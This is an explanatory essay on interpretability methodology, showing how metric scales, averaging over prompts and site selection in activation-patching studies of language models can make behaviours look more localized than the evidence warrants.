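# How aggregation choices in interpretability metrics inflate claims about where a behaviour is located

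## How patching experiments produce a claim about location

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Much of their work is localization, the search for the internal parts a behaviour depends on. They might conclude that a language model recalls facts in its middle layers, or that 26 of its components complete a certain kind of sentence. Such conclusions rest on thousands of measurements, one for each combination of a text and an internal part. Researchers aggregate these measurements by averaging them, picking out the largest or counting those above a cutoff. Any of these methods can make a behaviour look more localized than the measurements warrant.

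### The parts of a language model

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector of numbers called an embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how heads and MLPs share information through the residual stream, a vector at each position that is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Every head and MLP reads from the residual stream and adds its output to it.

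After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

P(token) = exp(logit of that token) / sum of exp(logit) over the whole vocabulary

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between logits affect them. Many studies therefore report the logit difference, the logit of the correct token minus that of a chosen wrong one.

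A site is a place in this structure where a researcher can intervene. It may be coarse, such as the residual stream at one layer and one token position, or fine, such as one attention head or a single connection between two heads.

### Activation patching on one prompt pair

Activation patching replaces an activation (an internal value) in one run of a model with its value from another run and measures how the output changes. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) explains the method with two prompts about landmarks.

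1. Clean run. The researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", to which the answer is "Paris", and stores the activations.
2. Corrupted run. The researcher runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" and records the output, which should now favour "Rome".
3. Patched run. The researcher runs the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrites the activation at one site with the stored value from the Eiffel Tower run. Everything after that site recomputes as usual.

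The patching effect is the difference in some output metric between the patched run and the corrupted run. Suppose "Paris" has a probability of 0.60 in the clean run, 0.02 in the corrupted run and 0.20 in the patched run. The patching effect is then 0.18, and the patch has restored 31% of the 0.58 that the corruption removed.

The result concerns only what differs between the two prompts. Both are in English and both ask for the location of a landmark, so patching a component that handles either of those facts will have no effect, even if the model needs that component. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that patching in activations from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" would instead show where the model represents the prompt's language.

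The result also depends on the direction of the patch. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run, as above, is called denoising and tests whether a site is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies corrupted activations into a clean run and tests whether the site is necessary to maintain the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy circuit to show that the two tests can give different results. If an output needs both A and B, denoising either one alone does nothing, while noising either one breaks the behaviour. If A or B alone is enough, the pattern reverses. Patching in only one direction can therefore miss a site that the model uses.

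### Two ways to corrupt a prompt

The Colosseum prompt is an example of token replacement. The researcher swaps the key tokens for related ones, keeping the number of tokens equal so that positions line up between the runs. The second prompt is ordinary text with its own answer ("Rome"), which is a natural wrong token to use in the logit difference.

The alternative is to keep the original prompt and corrupt it with Gaussian noise. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) added noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, with a standard deviation three times that of the model's embeddings. This method works for facts that have no suitable matching prompt. But it supplies no specific wrong answer to compare with the right one, and it gives the model inputs unlike anything in its training. The choice of corruption can change which sites appear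 important.

### The indirect object identification task

Much of the evidence on patching comes from one small task, indirect object identification (IOI). The model reads an unfinished sentence, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", and should continue with "Mary", the name that occurs only once. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied this task in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Over 100,000 sentences, the model gave the correct name a higher probability than the repeated name 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56 between the two. The mean probability of the correct name was 49%.

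Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads. A circuit is a subset of components said to carry out a behaviour. In this one, duplicate token heads detect the repeated name, S-inhibition heads reduce later heads' attention to it, and name mover heads copy the remaining name to the output.

A common corruption for IOI changes the second "John" to "Mary", which reverses the right answer. Nanda (2023), in *Attribution Patching*, patched the residual stream at every layer and position for one such pair. In the early layers the effect was at the changed name. Around layers 7 and 8 it moved to the final token and stayed there. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) found a similar shift from subject to final token in a much larger model, OLMo-2-13B, on sentences about who saw whom. Nanda cautions that such a map tracks where a piece of information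 is, not what the model computes from it. *Weight Patching* (2026) makes the related point that an important activation at a module does not establish that the module's own parameters implement the capability.

### From the effect table to a claim

One prompt pair is a weak basis for a claim. GPT-2 small has a standing preference for "John" over "Mary" worth about one logit in Nanda's example, a third of the whole logit difference, and it has nothing to do with the task. Running the pair in both directions cancels that bias, and using many pairs smooths out accidents of wording. So researchers repeat the experiment over many prompts and many sites. The full set of results is the effect table:

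E(i, s) = metric in the patched run for prompt pair i and site s − metric in the corrupted run for prompt pair i

Every entry costs a separate run of the model. When Zhang and Nanda swept all 144 heads of GPT-2 small over 500 IOI prompts, the table had 72,000 entries. What a reader sees is a heatmap of 144 squares, or the names of a few heads. Up to six decisions lie between the table and the claim:

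1. Scale. The researcher chooses the metric for the entries, such as a probability or a logit difference.
2. Averaging over prompts. Each site's column of effects becomes one mean, which reduces 72,000 numbers to 144.
3. Pooling of layers. The researcher averages or adds the effects of neighbouring layers, or patches several layers at once, which changes the experiment as well as the summary.
4. Selection of sites. The researcher singles out the sites with the largest values, often only the maximum.
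5. Threshold. A cutoff separates the sites that count from the rest. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was two standard deviations away from the mean effect.
6. Comparison with a null model. The researcher applies the same procedure to a system or task known to lack the mechanism, to learn what it returns when there is nothing to find.

Not every study makes all six, and some make them in a different order. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), a study of vectors that steer a model towards a task, summarizes its patching results by taking the maximum over layers for each case before aggregating over cases. This can produce a higher score than aggregating over cases first. If one prompt has effects of 1 and 0 at two layers and another has 0 and 1, averaging over prompts first gives each layer 0.5, so the best layer scores 0.5. Taking the maximum over layers first gives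 each prompt 1, so the average is 1, although neither layer works for both prompts.

### Three strengths of localization claim

The weakest localization claim is that a site has an effect. If the site was chosen in advance, this claim requires only an average effect clearly larger than sampling noise, on stated prompts and with a stated corruption. Calling the site "sufficient" can overstate the result. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, calls a component sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. A denoising patch tests something weaker, because the rest of the model keeps running and still handles everything that the two prompts have in common.

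A stronger claim is that the effect is concentrated at the site. Supporting it requires measuring the effects at other sites on the same scale and having some idea of how uneven the effects would be without the mechanism. Meng and colleagues published a map of effects across sites in GPT-2 XL, averaged over 1,000 facts. Corrupting the subject lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points, and restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. They used this and related maps to place factual recall in the MLPs of the middle layers at that token.

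Patching effects at different layers overlap, so the 47% obtained by dividing 8.7 by 18.6 is not layer 15's share of the effect. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a component restored at one layer has already received clean input from all the layers before it. Restoring layer 14 or layer 16 would supply much of the same information, so the effects across layers can add up to far more than 18.6 points.

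The strongest claim about location is that other sites do not matter. Patching one site at a time cannot establish this, because a site's effect may be small only because another component can do the same job. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend a separate experiment to confirm the claim, which replaces all activations outside the proposed circuit at once, on prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to track, and checks that the behaviour persists.

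Wang and colleagues ran this type of test on their IOI circuit. They replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over sentences containing three unrelated names. The circuit alone kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. This is good evidence that the circuit's 26 heads can do most of the task, but it doesn't show whether the model also relies on other heads. When the team disabled all the name mover heads together, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over the copying.

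Wang and colleagues therefore added a completeness test, in which they removed the same set of heads from the circuit and from the full model and checked whether the two still performed alike. The gaps were small for randomly chosen sets and for whole classes of heads, but a search for bad cases found gaps as large as 3.09, against an original logit difference of 3.56. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) observes that they never stated that their circuit exhausts all causal pathways. This is true but a little harsh, since they tested for completeness and reported the failure.

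The table also omits interactions between sites. A head's effect, measured with the rest of the model intact, might change when another head changes. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) measured this for S-inhibition heads and name mover heads by also running the combinations that single-site patching omits. With the name mover's output held fixed, changing the S-inhibition head altered the name mover's effect by 2.62% of its typical size in the median run, though the worst state within a typical run reached 17.4%. Adding up separate effects is therefore a fair approximation for these heads, but single-site measurements alone could not have shown this.

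### Biased numbers and misread numbers

A localization claim can be inflated in two ways, one of which is that the reported number is too high. Suppose that none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads affected some task, and that independent, normally distributed noise scattered their measured averages around zero with a standard deviation of 0.02. The largest average would still be about 0.05. A researcher who picks that head because it scored highest, and then reports the same score as its effect, overstates the effect through selection bias.

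The other is that the number is correct but readers think it measures something else. Statisticians call the quantity that a number is meant to estimate its estimand. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, compare the estimand that a paper's narrative implies with the one that its method recovers. Patching recovers an average change in output under a particular intervention, but the narrative often implies that the patched components are the mechanism. The average also depends on which interventions are tested, and *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats the population of interventions behind a patching metric as part of the claim.

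The IOI circuit's 26 heads make up 1.1% of GPT-2 small's pairs of head and token position. This figure is easy to misread as the share of the model that performs the task, but it leaves out the MLPs, which Wang and colleagues did not search. With all the MLPs after the first layer disabled, the model cannot do the task at all. *Steerable but Not Decodable* reports perfect recovery for several tasks at specific layers in most of its models, but the mean over all cases and layers is only 0.275 to 0.295 for the Llama models. Perfect recovery shows that some layer is enough on an easy task, whereas the mean describes a typical layer on a typical case.

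The two faults need different remedies. Testing on fresh prompts exposes selection bias, because the winning head's score falls back towards its true value. A misread number will replicate on fresh prompts, so researchers have to reword the claim or run the experiment needed to support it.

It is hard to say how common misreading is. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence. They graded each claim largely by its verbs, such as "encodes" or "mediates", which some researchers use by convention, without a strong causal meaning. Joshi and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the field's unsettled terminology and do not conclude that the underlying findings are unreliable.

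## Choosing the scale: probability, logit difference or odds ratio

Each entry in the effect table is a change in some measure of the model's output. The same patch can have a large effect on one measure and almost none on another. The choice of measure can therefore make a behaviour look concentrated at a few sites or spread over many, even before any averaging or selection.

### The measures in common use

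In the definitions below, r is the correct token, w is a chosen wrong token and LD is the logit difference, logit(r) − logit(w). "Before" means the run without the patch and "after" means the same run with it.

1. Probability change: P(r) after − P(r) before.
2. Log-probability change: log P(r) after − log P(r) before. Only the ratio of the two probabilities matters here, so a fall from 0.6 to 0.3 counts the same as a fall from 0.06 to 0.03.
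3. Normalized logit difference: (patched LD − corrupted LD) / (clean LD − corrupted LD). It is 0 if a denoising patch changes nothing and 1 if the patch fully restores the clean run's logit difference.
4. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: the sum, over all tokens t, of P(t) in the clean run × log[P(t) in the clean run / P(t) in the other run]. It is zero when the two output distributions are identical. The patching effect is the corrupted run's divergence minus the patched run's.
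5. Accuracy: the share of prompts on which the correct token is the model's top choice. A common variant, interchange accuracy, is the share of patches after which the model gives the answer that the patch should produce.
6. Two-token log odds ratio: log( [P(r) / P(w)] before × [P(w) / P(r)] after ). It is positive when the patch shifts the odds from r towards w.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) describes the normalized logit difference as standard practice. Some studies use the probability difference, P(r) − P(w), which lies between −1 and 1. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to locate logical reasoning. *Beyond Patching* (2026) reports it alongside the logit difference for tasks where logits can mislead, for example because neighbouring vocabulary items absorb much of the probability. The probability difference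 also suits tasks with many right answers. If a model must complete a range of years with a later year, a researcher can add up the probabilities of all the later years and subtract those of the rest.

### The log odds ratio is a change in logit difference

Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) use the two-token log odds ratio in *CausalGym* to compare methods for finding grammatical features inside language models. One pair of prompts is "The author near the senators", which should be followed by "is", and "The authors near the senators", which should be followed by "are". Arora et al. patch from the plural prompt into the singular one and measure how far this moves the odds from "is" to "are".

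Within a single run, the softmax function divides the exponential of every logit by the same total. The total cancels when one probability is divided by another:

log[P(is) / P(are)] = logit(is) − logit(are) = LD

Applying this to the run before and after the patch gives:

log odds ratio = LD before − LD after

The log odds ratio is therefore exactly the fall in the logit difference, so a paper that reports both for the same patch has reported one measurement twice. Heimersheim and Nanda advise researchers to compute several metrics, because agreement among them is stronger evidence than any one alone. That is good advice when the metrics can disagree, but these two cannot. Normalizing the logit difference only divides it by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. This doesn't change the ranking of sites on a single prompt, but it can change comparisons between prompts because each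 prompt is divided by its own gap.

### Other quantities with the same name

"Log odds" can also refer to a single token. In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) told Llama-2 chat models to complete factual statements without using a forbidden word, which in some prompts was the right answer. They measured log[p / (1 − p)], where p is the probability of the right answer. This compares the right answer with all other tokens together, which suits a task where the model can obey the ban by saying any other word.

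Raising a token's logit by some amount c, with the other logits fixed, raises its one-token log odds by exactly c. If p is the token's probability, x is its logit and S is the sum of the exponentials of all the other logits, then p / (1 − p) = exp(x) / S, so the log odds is x − log S. Probability and log probability can change very little when the logit rises. Moving a token from 99% to 99.9999% takes an increase of 9.22 in its logit, as *Forbidden Facts* points out, but the probability rises by less than one percentage point and the log probability by only 0.01.

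Unlike the two-token ratio, the one-token log odds depends on every other token through S. A patch that only raises the logits of twenty unrelated words will lower the log odds, even though the ratio between r and w stays the same.

Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, use a modified ratio that follows one token across two prompts. Part of their study concerns negative polarity items, words such as "any" and "ever" that need a suitable context, such as a negation. "Any" fits after "No student has liked" but not after "The student has liked". Whether a context permits "any" has little to do with the probability of a particular alternative, so they left the alternative out. Rearranged, their score for "any" is the sum of two quantities:

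- the log probability that "any" gains when an activation from the sentence with "No" goes into the sentence with "The"
- the log probability that "any" loses when an activation from the sentence with "The" goes into the sentence with "No"

The modified score is a pair of log-probability changes, one for each direction of patching. The softmax totals come from different runs, so they no longer cancel. A patch that spreads the model's probability over more words can therefore change this score without affecting the choice between "any" and "some".

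Kumon and Yanaka also studied filler-gap dependencies, the link between a word such as "who" and the later gap in the sentence that it fills. They show that the modified ratios add up to the CausalGym ratios when the data contain every pair of prompts in both orders, as their filler-gap data do. Their data on negative polarity items contain only one order, so the equality doesn't hold there. A score of 3 therefore means something different for the two phenomena, although the formula is the same. This difference in units matters less for the pattern of scores across components, which is the study's main comparison, than for their sizes.

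### A worked example

Suppose a researcher runs a noising patch on two prompts. On prompt A, the correct token's probability falls from 0.6 to 0.2 and the wrong token's rises from 0.1 to 0.4. On prompt B, each of these probabilities is a tenth as large.

The odds start at 6 to 1 in favour of the correct token on both prompts and end at 2 to 1 in favour of the wrong one. The log odds ratio is log(6 × 2) = log 12 = 2.48 both times. The other measures give the following results, if the remaining tokens keep their relative proportions:

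| Measure | Prompt A: 0.6 and 0.1 become 0.2 and 0.4 | Prompt B: 0.06 and 0.01 become 0.02 and 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in probability of the correct token | −0.40 | −0.04 |
| Change in probability difference | −0.70 | −0.07 |
| Change in log probability of the correct token | −1.10 | −1.10 |
| Change in one-token log odds | −1.79 | −1.14 |
| Change in logit difference | −2.48 | −2.48 |
| KL divergence from the clean run | 0.43 | 0.04 |
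| Preferred token of the two | changes | changes |

The patch has ten times as large an effect on prompt A as on prompt B when measured by probability, but the same effect on both when measured by logit difference. Both descriptions are accurate. The equal logit-difference scores are informative about whether the site shifts the model from one token towards the other, since the site may be adding the same vector to the residual stream each time. Prompt B is a weak case if the question is what the model will output. The model had 93% of its probability on other tokens before the patch and 94% afterwards, so it would probably have output something else either way.

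### Why probability can sharpen a map

A small increase in a token's logit raises its probability p by about p(1 − p) times that increase. This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.01 or 0.99, so the same increase has about 25 times as much effect in the middle of the range as near the ends. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, a component that adds 2 to a logit can increase the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

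Denoising experiments often start with the correct token at a low probability, because the corruption has removed most of it. Suppose the token starts at 0.01, and patching one site raises its logit by 2 while patching another raises it by 4. Its probability rises to 0.07 and 0.36 respectively. The stronger site has twice the effect of the weaker one on the logit but nearly six times the effect on the probability, so the weaker site would almost disappear on a heatmap of probabilities. The contrast shrinks near the top of the probability range. Patches that raise the logit by 6 and by 8 bring the probability to 0.80 and 0.97, which look much alike.

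Heimersheim and Nanda show the effect in GPT-2 medium, with the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". Around layer 17, a modest increase in the logit difference appears as a jump in probability. After layer 18, the probability hardly changes. Someone who saw only the probability curve could easily conclude that the model computes the answer at one layer.

One argument for logits as the more natural unit is that the residual stream is a sum. If a head always lowers the repeated name's logit by 1, it contributes 1 to the logit difference regardless of what the other heads have done, whereas its effect on probability depends on all of them. But effects on logits are only approximately additive, because the model rescales the residual stream before computing logits and some components respond to what earlier ones have written. In *Forbidden Facts*, the effects of single components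 in log odds added up to less than their joint effect, even though the patches left out any influence of one component on another's output.

Differences in confidence can also distort comparisons between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies probability-based patching to models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Within a model, the peak was sharper for facts the model was more confident about, but it stayed at the same site. A taller peak in one model could therefore reflect greater confidence rather than a more localized mechanism. The study also compared models at matched confidence, and a gap between masked diffusion and left-to-right models remained.

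### The factual recall experiment

Zhang and Nanda showed in 2023 how much the scale could alter a well-known result. Meng and colleagues had used probability to place factual recall at the last token of the subject. Zhang and Nanda returned to the same model, GPT-2 XL, and patched groups of five neighbouring MLP layers at every token position. They added up the effects over all layers, then divided the total for the last subject token by the total for the middle subject tokens:

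| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With token replacement, the last subject token has a large lead by probability but only a small one by logit difference. With noise, the last subject token still leads by probability, but the middle tokens have a larger total by logit difference. Zhang and Nanda found the same tendency with other window sizes.

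Switching the metric changed the ratio by a factor of 3.5 under token replacement and 2.3 under noise. Switching the corruption changed it by a factor of 2.5 on the probability scale and 1.6 on the logit scale. In this experiment, the choice of metric mattered about as much as the choice of corruption, which changes the experiment itself.

None of the four ratios can be treated as correct, because nobody has an independent measure of how much each of these tokens contributes. The figure of 0.77 also depends on the choice of wrong answer, which Zhang and Nanda took from the matching token-replacement prompt. Still, the ratios are higher by probability, as one would expect if softmax enlarges the strongest effects and shrinks the rest. The last subject token has an effect by both metrics, but how strongly recall appears to be concentrated there depends on the scale.

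### The head that probability missed

Some components reduce the model's preference for the correct answer, such as the two negative name mover heads in the IOI circuit. Using token replacement, Zhang and Nanda detected both heads with logit difference and with KL divergence, but with probability they missed head 10 in layer 11 (11.10).

The correct name had an average probability of 0.03 in the corrupted run. Probability cannot fall below zero, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. The mean effect was 0.003 and the standard deviation 0.015, so a negative head needed an effect of −0.027 or lower to pass Zhang and Nanda's cutoff of two standard deviations from the mean. Head 11.10 had an effect of −0.022, which missed the cutoff even though it removed almost three quarters of the correct name's probability.

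Under Gaussian noise the correct name kept a probability of 0.13, so the probability had more room to fall, and both heads passed the test. Zhang and Nanda also tried a harsher corruption that replaced all the names in the sentence with unrelated ones, which reduced the probability of the original name to 0.0005. They could then detect both negative heads by logit difference but neither by probability.

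This bias can make a behaviour look tidier than it is, with fewer active sites than the model has. Patching a site into a corrupted run can raise the probability of the correct answer a lot but can hardly lower it, so a map of probabilities can miss sites that oppose that answer. The effect was modest in the IOI experiment. Under token replacement, Zhang and Nanda found the same number of name mover heads and S-inhibition heads with either metric, and missed one head when they used probability.

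### What the logit difference leaves out

The logit difference depends on only two tokens, which is often an advantage. Zhang and Nanda describe a hypothetical head that raises the logits of all names equally. The head helps the model produce a name but not choose between Mary and John, so its effect cancels out of the logit difference. For the same reason, the logit difference doesn't measure probability that moves from both names to another token.

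Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch can score well by breaking the model. Suppose the clean run has a logit difference of +3.4, and the corrupted run gives the correct token a probability of 0.02 and the wrong token 0.60, a logit difference of −3.4. A patch scrambles the activations so badly that both tokens end up with the same tiny probability. The logit difference is now 0, halfway between the two runs, so the normalized score is 0.5. The site appears to restore half of the behaviour, although the model is producing nonsense. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend looking at the two answers separately, which here would show that the correct token had also lost probability.

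Another safeguard is to require the compared answers to keep a minimum share of the probability. *Test, then Route* (2026), a study of how models follow conditional rules in a prompt, counts a change of answer only if the two candidates together keep at least 0.30 of the probability. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) tracks the same total, which it calls "anchor mass", in tests of whether a model treats something as real. The total was often low, so the researchers checked the results by sampling full responses and having another model grade them. The two methods agreed on the direction of the main differences, though after one stage of training both differences were close to zero.

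The log odds ratio also has no upper bound. If a model starts with odds of 20 to 1 for "is", a patch that scores 6 would make the odds 20 to 1 for "are". A patch that scores 12 would make them about 8,000 to 1, but the model's output would differ very little between the two. Arora and colleagues found a score almost this high when they tested distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction in activation space so that swapping the activation along it produces the desired output. On the model Pythia-1B, its overall score, a summary across positions and layers, was 10.74, equivalent to multiplying the odds by about 46,000. A ranking among scores this high can depend on differences between probabilities that are already close to 0 or 1.

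A more basic concern is that the chosen pair of tokens may not represent the behaviour at all. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) tested this before searching for a circuit for anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number mentioned earlier. The study measured how closely the shift in the logit difference between the correct answer and the anchor correlated with the shift in the model's expected answer. For high anchors, the correlation was 0.73 in a Qwen base model and 0.75 in a Llama base model, but only 0.18 in an instruction-tuned Llama model. The average shift went in the expected direction in every model, and the researchers considered this enough to proceed. With a correlation of 0.18, however, the metric is a weak indicator of which prompts produce strong anchoring, and a circuit found with it could be responsible for something else.

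### Partial effects and changed answers

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, scored the same patches on a continuous scale and a discrete one. They patched GPT-2 small on IOI sentences so that it would give the repeated name instead of the correct one. Their continuous measure was the fractional logit difference (LD) decrease, 1 − (LD after / LD before). It is 0% if the patch has no effect and 100% if the model ends up with no average preference between the names. Their discrete measure, interchange accuracy, was the share of patches after which the model predicted the repeated name.

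| What they patched, at the final token around layer 8 | Fractional logit difference decrease | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the MLP found by DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction in the residual stream found by DAS | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Direction in the residual stream that most affects the name movers' attention | 111.5% | 45.1% |

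Before patching the MLP direction, the average logit difference was about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1 for the correct name. Patching reduces the logit difference by 46.7%, which brings the odds down to about 6 to 1. This is a substantial shift, but the model will still usually give the correct name. Makelov and colleagues prefer the continuous measure because circuits often have several components that send the same signal. Three components of this strength would together change the answer.

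The risk of a continuous scale is that it also registers partial effects that don't belong to the model's ordinary computation. Makelov and colleagues argue that the direction in this example is an illusion, because patching it activates a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. A researcher who had looked only at the interchange accuracy of 4.2% would probably not have investigated the direction further.

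The 111.5% decrease in the last row means that the model preferred the repeated name on average, yet it predicted that name after only 45.1% of the patches. A few very large shifts can pull the average past 100% while most prompts stay below it. The model may also have predicted a token other than the two names, which the logit difference would not show.

Accuracy also exaggerates how localised a behaviour is, because it is the most abrupt scale. If the answer changes once the logit difference has fallen by 3.5, a site that lowers it by 3.4 scores 0 on that prompt and a site that lowers it by 3.6 scores 1. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise against using discrete metrics such as accuracy to explore a model, but consider them well suited to confirming a proposed circuit, where the question is whether the model still answers correctly.

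Later work has strengthened the case for using accuracy in confirmation. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang et al., 2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits. It scored each circuit by KL divergence, then measured how well the circuit reproduced the full model's answers on new prompts. Among circuits found in language models by four automated methods, KL divergence favoured the circuit that reproduced the answers less well in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. Such reversals also occurred with logit difference and probability difference.

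Geng and colleagues argue that the failures also arise because replacing everything outside a circuit changes the inputs to the components inside it. They reversed 96 of 100 selected failures by restoring some of the original signals. Their standard also favours accuracy by design, so a researcher who wants to explain a model's confidence as well as its answers might prefer KL divergence for some of these pairs. But these results are a good reason to count answers directly when the claim is that a circuit reproduces them.

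### Numerical problems with KL divergence

KL divergence does not require choosing a wrong token, and it penalizes any departure from the clean output. However, as Heimersheim and Nanda note, it also picks up variation unrelated to the task. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that rounding can also turn very small probabilities into exact zeros, which makes the divergence infinite, as happened in Pythia-160M. The paper reported logit difference for tasks with single-token answers and probability difference for the others. Its experiments with KL divergence pointed to the same conclusions.

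In *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) identified a less visible fault in a widely used software library. When two distributions are nearly the same, their KL divergence is tiny, but the standard formulas compute it from much larger terms that almost cancel. Rounding errors can then exceed the true value. These errors affected 19% to 59% of the scores for connections in GPT-2 circuits, and repairing the code removed nearly all of them.

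An error of this kind changes a circuit only if it moves a connection across the cutoff for inclusion. Scores for sites with very small effects are the most vulnerable, and researchers rely on these scores when they claim that the rest of the model does not matter.

### Practice on newer models

Recent studies of larger models mostly favour logits, often because the answers start with very low or very high probabilities. In *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), a study of moral judgements in three language models, "Acceptable" had a probability below 0.1 on 59% of the examples. Measuring probability would have hidden most of the effects on those examples. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) compares average logit difference with average probability difference for sets of animate and inanimate words, and uses logits partly because the probability scores fell in a narrow range. *Layer-wise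 Target Propagation* (2026) describes a similar problem with very confident predictions. Methods that trace an output back through its gradient get almost no signal from the probability p of such a prediction, because the gradient is scaled by p(1 − p), which is close to zero when p is near 1.

Sometimes the choice makes little difference. *Weight Patching* compares KL divergence with a measure of similarity between internal activations, on a task about capital cities in Llama-3.1-8B, and finds that both identify nearly the same attention heads and MLP neurons. This result is more persuasive than agreement between logit difference and log odds ratio, because KL divergence and activation similarity are computed from different parts of the model and could have given different results. However, this is only one task, and neither measure is a probability or a logit difference.

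Reporting two scales takes little extra work because both come from the same runs. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) used both in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, a study of how Olmo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models answer multiple-choice questions. They used logits to see which layers promote or demote each answer letter. They used probabilities to see whether the letter was ahead of the rest of the vocabulary, to compare models whose logits have different ranges, and to help separate a gain for one letter from a general rise across all tokens.

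The logit difference is usually the better scale when searching for where a behaviour is located, because it registers partial effects and is less likely to hide sites that push against the answer. The claim that follows from the search may need a different scale. A large change in logit difference can support the claim that a head shifts the preference from John to Mary, but it is not enough to show that the model needs the head to answer correctly, which is a claim about accuracy.

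## Averaging over prompts

After choosing a scale, researchers usually replace each site's column in the effect table with its mean. The mean estimates how much patching the site would change the output on a prompt drawn at random from the dataset. Researchers often make a different kind of localization claim, such as that the model uses the site whenever it performs the task, and a mean alone cannot establish that.

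### What a mean leaves out

Suppose patching site A changes the logit difference by 0.3 on every prompt, while patching site B changes it by 3 on one prompt in ten and has no effect on the rest. Both sites have a mean effect of 0.3, so they would have the same colour on a heatmap. But site A contributes a little to the whole task, whereas site B may be essential for one type of sentence and irrelevant to all others.

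Other summaries distinguish the two sites, but which site ranks higher depends on the summary. In the table below, site B's one large effect is 4 instead of 3 so that the means differ too.

| Summary over ten prompts | Site A: 0.3 on all ten | Site B: 4 on one, 0 on nine | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.3 | 0.4 | B |
| Median | 0.3 | 0 | A |
| Share of prompts above 0.2 | 100% | 10% | A |
| Share of prompts above 0.5 | 0% | 10% | B |

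The median describes the effect on a typical prompt. It is zero for any site that has no effect on more than half of the prompts, however important the site is on the others. The share of prompts with an effect above a cutoff shows how widespread the effect is, but here raising the cutoff from 0.2 to 0.5 reverses the ranking.

Site B's mean also depends on the mix of prompts, which the researcher chooses. Wang and colleagues generated their IOI sentences from 15 templates. If each template is equally common, a head with an effect of 3 on one template and none on the others has a mean effect of 0.2. If five of the 15 templates were like that one, the same model would give a mean of 1.0.

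Effects of opposite sign can cancel out completely. A site that raises the logit difference by 2 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other half has a mean effect of zero. This can happen in automated circuit discovery, which scores every connection, or edge, between a model's components and keeps the edges with the highest scores. According to *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, these methods usually average each edge's score over prompts before ranking the edges by absolute size. Effects of opposite sign therefore cancel before the absolute value is taken.

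### Two ways to average a recovery score

A normalized score divides the patching effect on a prompt, e, by the gap between its clean and corrupted scores, g. There are two ways to average this recovery, e / g, over a dataset:

- Mean of ratios: the average of (e / g)
- Ratio of means: (the average of e) / (the average of g)

The ratio of means is a weighted average of the per-prompt recoveries, with weights proportional to g. The mean of ratios gives every prompt the same weight, even one whose clean and corrupted scores are almost equal.

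A single prompt with a very small gap can determine the result. Suppose that on each of nine prompts the gap is 4 and the patch adds 1, a recovery of 25%. On the tenth prompt the patch also adds 1, but the gap is only 0.05, so the recovery is 2,000%.

Mean of ratios = (9 × 0.25 + 20) / 10 = 2.225, or about 223%

Ratio of means = (9 × 1 + 1) / (9 × 4 + 0.05) = 0.277, or about 28%

If the tenth prompt's clean score were 0.1 lower and the effect stayed the same, the gap would be −0.05 and the recovery −2,000%. The mean of ratios would fall to about −178%, while the ratio of means would still be about 28%. The median of the ten recoveries is 25% in both cases.

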